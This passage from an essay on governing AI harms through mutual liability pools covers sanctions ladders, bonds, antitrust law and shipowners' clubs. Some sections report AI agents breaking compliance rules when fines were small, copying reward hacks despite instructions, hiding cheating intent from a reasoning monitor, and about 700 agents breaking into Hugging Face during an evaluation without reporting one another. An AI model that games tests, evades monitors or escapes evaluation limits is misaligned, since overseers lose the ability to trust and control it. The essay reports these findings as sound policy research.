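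With five runs of each kind and no significance tests, these differences could be due to chance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also helped design the record-keeping system they tested. Still, the results give little reason to think that fining Anchor more would have helped. Whoever wrote Anchor's instructions could have stopped most of the crime by changing them, and in a real pool that would usually be the deployer's job. Software that blocked criminal actions before they took effect stopped all of the crime.

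A penalty on the deployer can also influence an agent that is trying to save the deployer money, though the effect may be the opposite of what the pool's members want. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

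When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still always obeyed, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from obeying 100 per cent of the time to 34 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

People sometimes react the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced fines for lateness. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare.

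Telling the models that a peer company had been fined worked much better. With a more weakly worded rule and the same small fine, it raised Gemini's compliance from 12 to 80 per cent and Grok's from 8 to 92 per cent. This fits Ostrom's explanation of why small fines work. But when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline under these conditions, every model's compliance fell to 9 per cent or less. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and stronger models may behave differently.

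Agents don't necessarily punish one another sensibly either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had agents contribute to a shared fund and then penalise one another. Some versions punished higher contributors more, the reverse of what a pool needs, though a larger version targeted low contributors. The agents hardly ever retaliated, unlike Anchor and the other offenders in the simulated town.

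*PAVE* (2026) describes another experiment, in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Agents built on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents built on the older GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. A pool without penalties might attract firms in a similar way.

### Cheating that spreads after rejection

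Farmers on the canal who hear about a fine learn that stealing water is risky. AI agents that see a record of another agent's cheating can also learn how to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

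Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. This cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Because the line included both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed.

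Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. In teams where the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A pool should therefore take its first step before an agent's shortcut becomes part of the team's accepted work.

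Replacing the agent also seems to reduce repeated cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Replacement may therefore be an easy way to prevent repeats, provided that the deployer also removes the cheat from any record the new agent can read. Vaid did not test whether removing it stops the spread.

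Retraining is riskier. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning its intention to cheat in that reasoning. A pool that orders a developer to retrain a model should test the model's behaviour afterwards rather than rely on its explanations.

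Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. For some deployers, switching models may achieve more than any penalty.

### A ladder for deployers

Suppose one of the ten deployers from the earlier example stops having people review its agent's decisions, which saves it $1 million a year. If the pool catches such breaches one time in four, a penalty costs the deployer a quarter of its full amount on average. The penalty must therefore reach $4 million before skipping the review stops being profitable. That is twice the $2 million a year that each member expects to pay towards losses when all ten are careful, and it would be harsh for a first offence, particularly one that might be a mistake.

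A fine of $100,000 has an expected cost of only $25,000, so it can't deter by itself, and it might even look like a fee for skipping the review. A better first step is a warning without a fine, with a deadline for restoring the review and a follow-up check that makes a second breach harder to hide. If that check has a 90 per cent chance of catching a second breach, a penalty of just over $1.1 million is enough to deter it.

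The pool might use a ladder like this one, where all the figures are invented:

| Step | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | A first, short lapse | The deployer restores the review within 30 days, and the pool tells the other members and checks again |
| 2. Surcharge | The check finds another lapse | The deployer pays an extra $1.2 million |
| 3. Audit | Lapses continue, records are missing, or the breach looks deliberate | Inspectors examine past years at the deployer's expense, and it pays $1 million for each year it skipped the review |
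| 4. Suspension | The deployer fails to fix what the audit finds | The agent may act only with human approval, and the pool covers no new uses of it |
| 5. Expulsion | The deployer refuses to comply | The deployer leaves after a notice period |

If the first sanction is only a warning, a deployer can plan to skip the review until it gets one. With a one-in-four chance of detection each year, it would skip the review for four years on average and save $4 million. A deliberate breach should therefore go straight to the audit. The deployer would then owe $4 million on average, the same as under the single large penalty, while a firm whose review lapsed for a month would get a warning. The audit depends on honest records, so the pool should count a year with missing records as a year without review.

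Sanctions also have to reflect how serious a breach is, as they did in the communities Ostrom studied. A first breach that empties thousands of bank accounts should bring a heavier sanction than the warning letter sent for a late form.

Even sensible graduated sanctions do damage if one member controls the evidence. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated agents split among three organisations, one of which kept the only log and was programmed to cheat. The simulation upheld all 55 of that organisation's false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about its own agents. When each organisation checked the records for itself, none of the false reports succeeded. A deployers' pool should compare logs from more than one source before it penalises anyone, and it needs an appeals process.

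### When expulsion hurts the wrong people

Expulsion from an irrigation system cuts off a farmer's water, but a deployer expelled from a liability pool can keep running its agents. If it then causes a $50 million loss and can pay only $12 million, the people it harmed are $38 million short. The pool would have covered that shortfall if the deployer had still been a member, so expulsion in this case moves the loss from the other deployers to people who had no say in the decision to expel.

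The fourth step in the ladder avoids the same harm during a suspension by limiting what the agent may do while keeping the cover for its existing uses. For example, requiring human approval for each transfer makes a payments agent slower and more expensive to run. This gives the deployer a reason to fix the problem, while its clients keep their protection.

Shipowners' mutual clubs can raise fees or refuse cover for a member that ignores their safety rules. Afroze's plan to recover compensation from members at fault would preserve the victims' cover and still make the firm at fault pay, but the amount recovered would still be limited. In the example above, the pool could recover at most $12 million, and the other nine members would pay the rest.

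A pool could reduce the harm from expulsion by continuing to pay injured outsiders for, say, six months after it gives notice. Meanwhile, it could tell the deployer's customers and any regulator that the cover is ending. A contract could also require the deployer to switch off its agents before it leaves, but a firm that has ignored four earlier steps may ignore that too. Only a regulator or a court could then force the firm to stop.

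Members may hesitate to expel anyone if they expect victims to go uncompensated as a result. The chemical industry's association had the power to expel members and never used it. Friedman expects frontier developers to discipline one another, but the threat of expulsion does little to discipline developers who don't believe it will be carried out. Intermediate sanctions, which a pool can use without leaving victims unprotected, probably matter more than expulsion.

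### Bonds and legal personality

If the problem is that an agent has no money, its deployer could set aside a bond to pay for any harm the agent does. Some people would go further and let the agent itself own the money and be sued for it, as a company can.

Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who were not legal persons. A master could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to do business with. Mukherjee and Chang explain that if the slave acted on the master's orders, the master owed the full debt. If the business merely related to the fund, creditors could recover only up to the fund's value.

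A bond makes money available even if the deployer is bankrupt or hard to find, so the pool could pay small claims quickly. It also suits graduated sanctions, since the pool could require a larger bond after each incident. A deployer that wants its money back would have a reason to supervise the agent.

Legal personality is harder to justify. The case for it is strongest when nobody clearly caused a loss. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool. If the first agent were a legal person with assets, the copyright owners could sue it.

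But legal personality could leave victims with less money if it shields the deployer. Suppose an agent with a $100,000 bond causes a $2 million loss, and its deployer has another $1.5 million. The victims receive $1.6 million if the deployer is liable for whatever the bond doesn't cover, but only $100,000 if the agent alone is liable. Firms would then have a reason to assign risky projects to agents with small bonds.

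Bonds are also hard to set when an agent runs as many copies. If a thousand copies share one bond, a fault that affects them all will exhaust it almost immediately. If each copy needs its own $100,000 bond, the deployer has to tie up $100 million, most of which will never be needed.

There is also little reason to think that losing the bond would deter the agent. Penalties deter companies because owners and managers lose money or jobs, though Mukherjee and Chang note that lawyers still debate whether fines punish companies adequately. With an agent, the only people who could suffer such losses are those at the firms that built and run it, and the law can fine those firms directly. A developer could train an agent to protect its balance, but the agent might then learn to hide incidents that would reduce it.

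Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood for AI agents. They would have courts examine an agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the choices people made when they built and used it. A bond is compatible with this approach as long as it only pays victims first and the firms remain liable for the rest.

### The ladder and the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined during a cybersecurity evaluation, is an easier case than most because OpenAI both developed and deployed those agents. One firm could therefore pay for the damage, change the model and redesign the test.

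The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, thinks the unwanted behaviour probably spread from agent to agent. Its *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop what the others were doing. It also cautions that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced agents that were inclined to misbehave anyway.

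Suppose OpenAI had belonged to a pool of frontier developers with a ladder of sanctions like the one above. It would make more sense to count the break-in as one incident on OpenAI's record than to count each agent separately. Counting 700 offences would take OpenAI past every step in a single day, and treating each agent as a first offender would produce 700 warnings. Since the agents harmed an outside company, the pool would skip the warning and start with the audit.

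The first step, before any penalty, would be to stop the agents and clear the message board. This would prevent an immediate repeat, but new copies of the same model might still look for ways to cheat, so the audit would have to examine both the model and the barriers meant to isolate it. OpenAI would pay for the audit and for Hugging Face's losses up to its retention, and the pool would compensate Hugging Face for the rest. Until the repairs passed inspection, OpenAI could run similar tests only while someone with the power to stop them was watching.

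Other developers got much of their information from METR's investigation. They need to know which barriers failed, but given Vaid's results, they should keep usable details of the attack out of any record their own agents can read.

Reassuring the other members would be harder. They would want OpenAI to pay enough to show that carelessness is expensive. But they run large numbers of agents too, and a developer that expects the next accident to be its own has a reason to vote for a small penalty.

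## Making the rules, settling disputes and gaining legal recognition

A pool can't decide what OpenAI should pay for a break-in until its members have agreed on a rule and on who will apply it. Valencia's farmers made their own rules and chose who would apply them, and officials didn't interfere. Ostrom's third, sixth and seventh principles cover rule-making, dispute resolution and the right to organize. AI companies can write rules and set up a tribunal by contract, but they can't grant themselves legal recognition, and competitors who agree on prices and safety rules risk breaking antitrust law.

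### A mutual for frontier developers

In September 2026, Dattani and two AIUC colleagues, Trout and Kvist, published their plan for a mutual of frontier developers. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Derek Mobley's hiring case against Workday supports their point about speed. He sued in February 2023, and the judge will not hear arguments about breaking up the group of plaintiffs until March 2027. A mutual's members would pay for one another's catastrophes, so they would want to know what caused them.

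As the mutual's owners, the developers would normally elect its board. How they divide the votes affects who can set standards. Suppose five developers pay 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the contributions (these and later figures are invented). If votes are proportional to contributions, the two largest can pass any standard on their own. If each developer has one vote, the three smallest can impose a standard on the two that pay 60 per cent of the contributions. Requiring a majority of both members and contributions would force the two groups to compromise, but it would also make a necessary standard easier to block.

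Trout doubts that such a mutual will form by itself. He wants the law to make the major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised mutual. He calls this mandate "narrow, deep and restrictive", as opposed to "broad, shallow and permissive". It is narrow because it leaves out routine losses, where he thinks market forces already give firms more reason to be careful. It is restrictive because it bars pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure.

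Without that rule, a developer could put $1 billion into a captive (an insurer it owns) and buy $1 billion of cover from it. The money would be there for victims, but none of it would come from outsiders, so nobody else would have a reason to inspect the developer or refuse to cover it. In a mutual of five developers, four competitors would also lose money in a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to do both.

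Having only one insurer would also stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. But a developer the mutual turned away would have nowhere else to buy the cover that the law required.

Trout's mandate would do little for the bookkeeper, because market forces protect customers better than they protect other people, and the hiring software's customer is the retailer that rejected her.

### Who gets a vote

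The Valencian farmers who voted on the irrigation rules also ran short of water when the rules were bad. When a mutual's rules are bad, its members pay only for the harm that turns into claims. If that is a quarter of the harm they cause, people who have no vote bear the rest.

In Afroze's pools, a board elected by vendors and deployers would set contributions, decide which risks to cover and require safety practices. Professional managers would handle claims. She suggests that pools could pay fixed sums for common claims. The sum for a discriminatory rejection, for example, could depend on the job's seniority and location.

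With fixed sums, applicants would not have to argue about what they had lost, but somebody has to choose the sums. Suppose a pool of ten members expects 100 valid claims a year. Paying $15,000 per claim instead of $30,000 would save each member $150,000 a year, so all ten would have a reason to vote for the lower figure.

One remedy is to put public trustees on the board. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf, has more public governors than industry ones. Adding three trustees to a board of ten pool members would achieve much less, because the members could outvote them. Trustees chosen by the members might also come to think like them.

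American asbestos trusts, which pay the victims of bankrupt manufacturers, offer another model. A court appoints someone to represent people who are not yet ill but may claim later. Committees of claimants' lawyers also have a say in how the trusts operate, and critics complain that these lawyers favour their current clients. Applicants whom a faulty AI tool will reject next year are in a similar position to future asbestos claimants, since they don't yet know that they have an interest in the pool's rules.

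The main objection to outside trustees is that they could weaken members' commitment. Experiments suggest that people respond better to penalties they voted for. A lender might resent having to pay a call because trustees who contribute nothing had voted for larger awards. It could then leave the pool if membership is voluntary, or tell the inspectors as little as possible if membership is compulsory.

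A limited veto might be a reasonable compromise. Trustees could block cuts to awards and narrower definitions of covered losses, while members kept control of contributions, inspections and penalties. This would let trustees protect applicants without letting them spend members' money on new kinds of claim. But trustees would also need a say in the first set of rules, because a veto over later changes would not help people those rules excluded.

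### One claim, from payment to blame

Suppose the retailer and its software vendor both belong to Afroze's pool for human resources. The bookkeeper files a claim giving the date of her application. The pool's staff find her score in the vendor's log and compare her application with those of people who got interviews. They conclude that the software lowered her score because of the gap in her work history and that she would otherwise have got the job. The pool pays her $30,000.

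It asks who was to blame only after that. She applied in June. The vendor had known since March that its software penalised career gaps, but it did not warn its customers until September. The retailer had promised that a person would review low scores, but its recruiter spent eight seconds on hers. A panel assigns 70 per cent of the blame to the vendor and 30 per cent to the retailer, so their shares are $21,000 and $9,000.

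Afroze would then have the pool recover its costs from the members at fault. If the pool recovers everything, it no longer insures members against their own carelessness, as ordinary liability insurance largely does. With twenty applicants in the bookkeeper's position, the vendor would owe $420,000 and the retailer $180,000, and both might question whether contributing to the pool had been worthwhile.

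The pool could instead recover 30 per cent from a careless member and the full amount from a member that hid a known fault. If the panel decided that both had only been careless, the vendor would pay $126,000, the retailer $54,000, and the pool the remaining $420,000. The hardest question would be whether the vendor's six months of silence counted as concealment, because that finding would add $294,000 to its bill.

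To divide the blame, the panel needs to know which version of the model scored her, what information the model used, and where the retailer had set the cut-off for rejection. It also needs a record of what the recruiter did and when, and any warnings the vendor sent. The vendor and the retailer each hold some of these records, so the pool should require both firms to keep them in a common format before any claim is made. If one firm's records are missing, the panel could presume that they would have counted against it.

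A lawsuit would require more from the bookkeeper. To prove disparate impact by age, she would need results for large numbers of applicants, which the firms hold and might fight to keep private. But a court is independent and its judgment is public, while a pool would be judging claims on its own money. She should be able to appeal to someone outside the pool, and the pool should publish its decisions without names so that other applicants can see how it treats similar cases.

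#### Channelling liability to one firm

The law could avoid the argument over blame by making one firm pay for everything, which lawyers call channelling. The Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions make a plant's operator liable for an accident without proof of fault, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. Neighbours know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each need to insure against the same accident. The result is similar under American law, where victims can still sue a supplier but the operator's cover pays.

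Trout finds that insurance works best as a form of regulation when the law channels liability in this way or imposes it regardless of fault. The insurer then knows which firm to monitor.

It is less clear which firm should bear the liability for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear operators are large and few, whereas hundreds of small retailers may deploy the same hiring tool. Channelling liability to the vendor would replace hundreds of insurance policies with one, and only the vendor can fix the model. But retailers would have less reason to read applications properly, since the vendor would pay for their mistakes.

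The vendor could ask for a right to recover money from careless retailers, but that would bring back the argument over blame. India's 2010 nuclear law similarly let operators claim against suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to sell reactors there for years afterwards.

#### Arbitration between insurers

Suppose instead that the retailer and the vendor have different insurers, and the retailer's insurer pays the bookkeeper. That insurer can then try to recover the vendor's share through arbitration. American insurers already settle large numbers of disputes this way, mostly over car accidents, through a non-profit called Arbitration Forums. Each side submits its evidence, and the arbitrator is usually a claims specialist from another insurer with no stake in the case.

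This is probably the closest modern counterpart to Valencia's water court, where the syndics of the other canals asked the questions. It works well for car accidents because insurers see thousands of similar cases and broadly agree on who is at fault in each type. Insurers have no such shared experience with hiring software, so the first arbitrators would need technical help.

| Route | What the bookkeeper must show | What the firms must produce | Main weakness |
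|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | A legal wrong, such as disparate impact, and her loss | Results for many applicants, often under a court order | Too slow and expensive for a $30,000 claim |
| Pool that pays first | That a member's software wrongly cost her the job | Both firms' logs | The pool judges claims on its own money |
| Liability channelled to the vendor | That the vendor's software wrongly cost her the job | Mainly the vendor's logs | The retailer has less reason to check scores |
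| Arbitration between insurers | Nothing more, because an insurer has already paid her | Both firms' logs, in a form the arbitrator can compare | It starts only after somebody has paid |

### Why competitors need permission

In Port Lameron, a fisher who disliked a local rule could ask officials to strike it down. An AI company might similarly be able to challenge a pool's rule in a US court under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company injured by such an agreement can claim three times its losses.

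Such a company could complain that a pool's members agree on a price (the contribution each pays for cover), adopt safeguards that raise everyone's costs, and punish or expel firms that fall short. Courts condemn plain price-fixing outright. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Good intentions are a weak defence for rules that restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price because they said cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. A pool would therefore have a stronger case if it argued that its rules make possible a kind of insurance nobody else sells, rather than simply that they make AI safer.

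The Court was more sympathetic to cooperatives in a 1985 case, in which a group of office-supply shops in the American Northwest that bought their stock together had expelled a member. It held that an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete. A pool of ten regional lenders could probably expel a member under this rule. The single mutual that Trout wants would find an expulsion harder to defend, because it would control cover that the law required developers to have.

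A summary of shared residual liability on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that frontier developers might agree to develop and share safety technology, or might find more efficient ways to reduce their shared risk. A law that made rivals pay for one another's disasters could therefore push them towards the sort of agreement that antitrust law restricts, so it should also specify which agreements are legal.

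### What insurance law allows

United States law already gives liability pools part of the permission they need. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where the states regulate it. To decide whether a practice qualifies, courts consider whether it spreads policyholders' risk, is central to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and involves only insurance companies.

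A mutual that sets contributions and shares losses would probably qualify for the exemption, but an agreement among its members to delay new models probably would not, since it concerns the products they sell to other people. The exemption also doesn't protect boycotts. In the 1980s, a group of states accused insurers of getting reinsurers to withhold cover to force the Insurance Services Office to narrow its standard liability policy. The Supreme Court let the main boycott claims proceed in 1993. Congress can also withdraw the exemption, as it largely did for health insurance in 2021.

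Another obstacle is that an American insurer normally needs approval from every state where it does business. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 removes this obstacle by letting firms with similar or related liabilities form a "risk retention group", obtain a licence in one state and cover members in every state. Doctors and hospitals have used such groups for malpractice claims.

A pool of lenders, or of vendors and retailers that use the same hiring software, could plausibly qualify. The Act forbids a group to exclude a firm solely to give its members a competitive advantage. It doesn't cover an employer's liability to its employees, so a pool might be able to cover a rejected applicant's claim but not an existing worker's claim over a promotion. State guaranty funds don't cover these groups, so a pool's failure could leave the bookkeeper unpaid.

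Trout argues for insurance partly because he regards its regulation as "more or less a solved problem". This is fair for solvency, since state regulators know how to check whether an insurer can pay claims. They have much less experience judging whether an insurer's safety rules give its owners an unfair advantage over a start-up.

European law has no general exemption for pools. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Until 2017, a regulation for insurers also exempted pools for their first three years if they covered new risks. That exemption might have suited AI pools, but without it firms have to judge for themselves whether a pool is legal, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 10 per cent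 of worldwide turnover.

Afroze wants a statute to give AI pools qualified immunity from antitrust law. She writes that shipowners' clubs have long had such protection because they are non-profit and serve the public. In Europe, at least, the clubs' protection has been more conditional. The European Commission approved their claim-sharing in 1999, largely because no club could offer such high cover alone, and only after they had loosened rules that limited competition among them. It investigated them again in 2010 and closed the case two years later without finding a breach. An AI pool could make the same argument about cover, but would have to show that its members couldn't buy enough insurance elsewhere.

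### The safety talks of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the frontier developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began exploring how far they could cooperate. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. The essay prompted the companies' talks, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

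Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He also wanted antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. He compared the collaboration to airlines helping one another with safety.

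Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were discussing different agreements. Companies can share a warning about a dangerous fault without competing any less, but agreeing to release models more slowly does reduce competition, and a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output. A liability pool falls somewhere between the two, depending on what its safety rules require.

The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion, and *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he did not name Anthropic. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI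 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much narrower antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a place for it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal gave any AI proposal slim odds of passing before the end of 2026. An exemption like this would help an incident-report pool but would not cover an agreement on contributions.

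By late September the three companies had provisionally named their organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan did not specify how it would enforce those standards. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

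This leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of its rules. SAFA would be voluntary and answer to no regulator. Its members would also not share losses, so a member that ignored the standards would do the others no harm, except perhaps to their reputations.

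On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The government has thus recognised the developers' right to police themselves, as Ostrom's seventh principle requires, but it opposes the exemption that some of them say they need to do so together.

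Lawyers mostly think existing antitrust law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, points to several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance could help. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts or say how many there were.

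Some experts recommend business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it intends to challenge a plan. A pool could submit its contribution formula and expulsion rules before collecting any money. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but it wouldn't stop an expelled member from suing.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different kind of recognition. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a strong reason to join, but people harmed by such misuse would have to collect from the customer, who may have no money. A pool preserves their claim against the developer and makes it more likely that they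 are paid.

### Keeping small firms in

Industries have used safety standards against competitors before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code most American states adopt, was due to vote on a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could not escape antitrust law by claiming they were only trying to influence legislation.

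Frontier developers would hold all the votes from the start, so they would not need to fill a meeting with supporters to win one. They could also shut out small firms unintentionally by requiring expensive audits. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but half for one that earns $40 million.

Similar worries have come up over SAFA. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in its first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people in the industry fear open-source developers will have little say in those standards.

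Exempting every small developer would be a mistake, because a small company with a dangerous model is least able to pay for a catastrophe. A mutual could instead charge for audits in proportion to revenue and admit any developer that meets published criteria. It should have an outside manager collect the computing power and revenue figures used to set each member's contribution, so that members don't learn one another's plans.

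Sharing losses seems to be the part of such a mutual least likely to turn it into a cartel, since each member still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The risk grows if the mutual also limits how fast its members develop new models. A public authority would be better suited to set those limits, because it doesn't profit when a start-up has to wait.

Refusals of membership will be the hardest disputes to settle. Developers in the mutual would have a legitimate reason to keep out a careless start-up, because they would have to help pay for any catastrophe it caused. They would also have a selfish reason to keep out a promising competitor, and a developer might not be sure which reason had decided its vote. An outside tribunal could hear appeals and check whether the mutual had ever accepted the same weakness in one of its founding members.

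## Pools within larger pools

A mutual of five developers or ten lenders is too small to pay for its worst possible year. Valencia's irrigators had a similar problem in a drought, which they dealt with together across their seven canals. Ostrom's eighth principle, nested layers, describes arrangements like this. Of her principles, this one has the closest counterpart in existing liability pools, because shipowners and nuclear operators have shared their largest losses in layers for decades.

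### The shipowners' clubs

Britain's first shipowners' mutuals were "hull clubs", formed in the eighteenth century by owners in ports outside London. Members shared the cost of damage to one another's ships. Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a history by one of today's clubs, explains that careful owners were subsidising careless ones. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London offered the careful owners better terms, so those owners left the clubs. The clubs kept the ships that the underwriters didn't want and went into decline.

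Mutuals revived in the nineteenth century, when owners became liable for much more. After a court case in 1836 showed that one collision could bankrupt an owner, insurers began to cover three-quarters of an owner's liability for collisions. They left the rest to the owner, presumably to encourage careful sailing. An 1846 law increased owners' liability for deaths. In 1855 a group of owners founded the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, now called Britannia, to cover deaths, injuries and the uninsured quarter of collision claims.

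In 1870 the *Westenhope* sank after leaving its agreed route, and its owners had to pay for all the lost cargo despite contract clauses that normally excused them. Shipowners set up the first "indemnity" club in 1874 to cover such claims. The older protection clubs soon added the same cover and became known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs.

The clubs cover only risks that most of their members run. An owner who signs an unusual contract that increases its liability normally bears the extra cost, unless the club approved the contract first. Under a similar rule, an AI pool would not cover a lender that was the only member letting an agent approve mortgages without human review.

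On 10 April 1899, six clubs agreed to share their largest claims. Cutler (2024), in *125th anniversary speech*, recalls that the agreement began as five handwritten pages, mostly signatures and stamps, and now runs to 135. Each club's retention, the part of a claim it bears itself before sharing the rest, has risen from £10,000 to $10 million. The clubs first bought reinsurance together in 1951. The UK Club led the group at the time, and Dawson Miller, senior partner at the firm that runs it, opposed the idea, so the other clubs met and approved it while he was at the Ascot races.

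Twelve clubs now belong to the International Group, and they insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Shipowners on the clubs' boards decide the Group's policy. The clubs renew their sharing agreement each year, and any club may leave at renewal.

### A $4 billion claim

Suppose a ship causes $4 billion of damage during the 2026–27 policy year. With the layers that UK P&I Club (2025) sets out for that year, the bill divides like this:

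| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The shipowner's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs | $90 million |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Joint reinsurance | $2.25 billion |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Extra reinsurance, bought to avoid a call | $1 billion |
| Above $3.35 billion | Shipowners in all twelve clubs, through a call | $650 million |

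The clubs get some of their reinsurance from Hydra, their own reinsurer in Bermuda, in which each club keeps its money separate from the others'. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance* explains that Hydra takes over the clubs' shares of any claim above $30 million. In 2026–27 it also pays up to $103.6 million of claims on the lowest layer of joint reinsurance. This lets the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to outside reinsurers.

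The call is limited too. An international convention lets shipowners limit their liability for most accidents to a sum based on the ship's size. According to a circular from one of the Norwegian clubs (Skuld, 2025), owners can be called on to pay up to 2.5 per cent of that sum for each ship. The owner of a ship with a $20 million limit under the convention would pay at most $500,000. Skuld puts the resulting overall limit at about $8 billion. The shipowner that caused the damage would have to pay anything above that.

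### The Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed and killed six construction workers. Federal investigators traced the blackout to one loose wire. The ship's liability insurer was Britannia, the oldest of the mutual clubs through which shipowners pool liability.

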